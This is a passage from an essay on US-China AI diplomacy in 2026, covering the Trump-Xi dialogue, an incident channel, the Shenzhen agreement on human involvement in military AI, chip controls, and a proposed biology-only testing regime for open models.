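During Trump's visit to China in May 2026, he and Xi agreed to hold a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). They formally established it at their September summit in Washington. The White House promised that the dialogue would meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI.) The two governments also agreed on a direct channel for alerting each other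 to serious AI incidents.

These are commitments to exchange views and information, and they don't limit what either country's companies may publish. An incident channel is useful when a government can still contain the damage, for instance by warning the other side about a flaw that attackers are exploiting, but it can't help either government recall a released model.

Analysts interviewed after the summit for ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) saw the same conflict of interests. They named AI-enabled terrorist attacks as a danger to both countries, but expected economic and military competition to prevent substantial cooperation soon. Trump had told reporters earlier that month, "Whoever wins with AI wins." Sarah Kreps of Cornell University said that both governments want to avoid a catastrophe, but that the value they place on AI in global competition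 makes aggressive joint action very difficult.

The leaders met again in Shenzhen in November. Bessent had said he expected the two sides to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). That would be a modest step towards the global tests Amodei wants. But Trump warned at the talks that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

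The main AI agreement between Trump and Xi that Bessent announced from Shenzhen was that AI should not launch major military operations without human involvement. This addresses a danger the two states pose to each other, and terrorists are not party to the agreement. In the same week, the Commerce Department tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips.

Bessent also said that a continued American lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people were using in cyberattacks. A lead helps in cybersecurity, because defenders with a better model can find and fix flaws first. It helps much less against a biological attack, because a better American model doesn't stop someone from using a Chinese one that is already on their computer.

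The agreement most likely to survive this rivalry would cover only biology. Both governments would require their companies to filter dangerous material out of open models and, before publishing them, to retrain them as an attacker might and test the results. Chinese companies could go on giving away strong general models, and Washington could keep its chip controls. Neither side would have to give up much that it wants for its army or its industry. The agreement would restrain models like A and leave the two countries free to compete over models like B. But each government would have to trust the other's test results, and so far they have promised only to compare methods.
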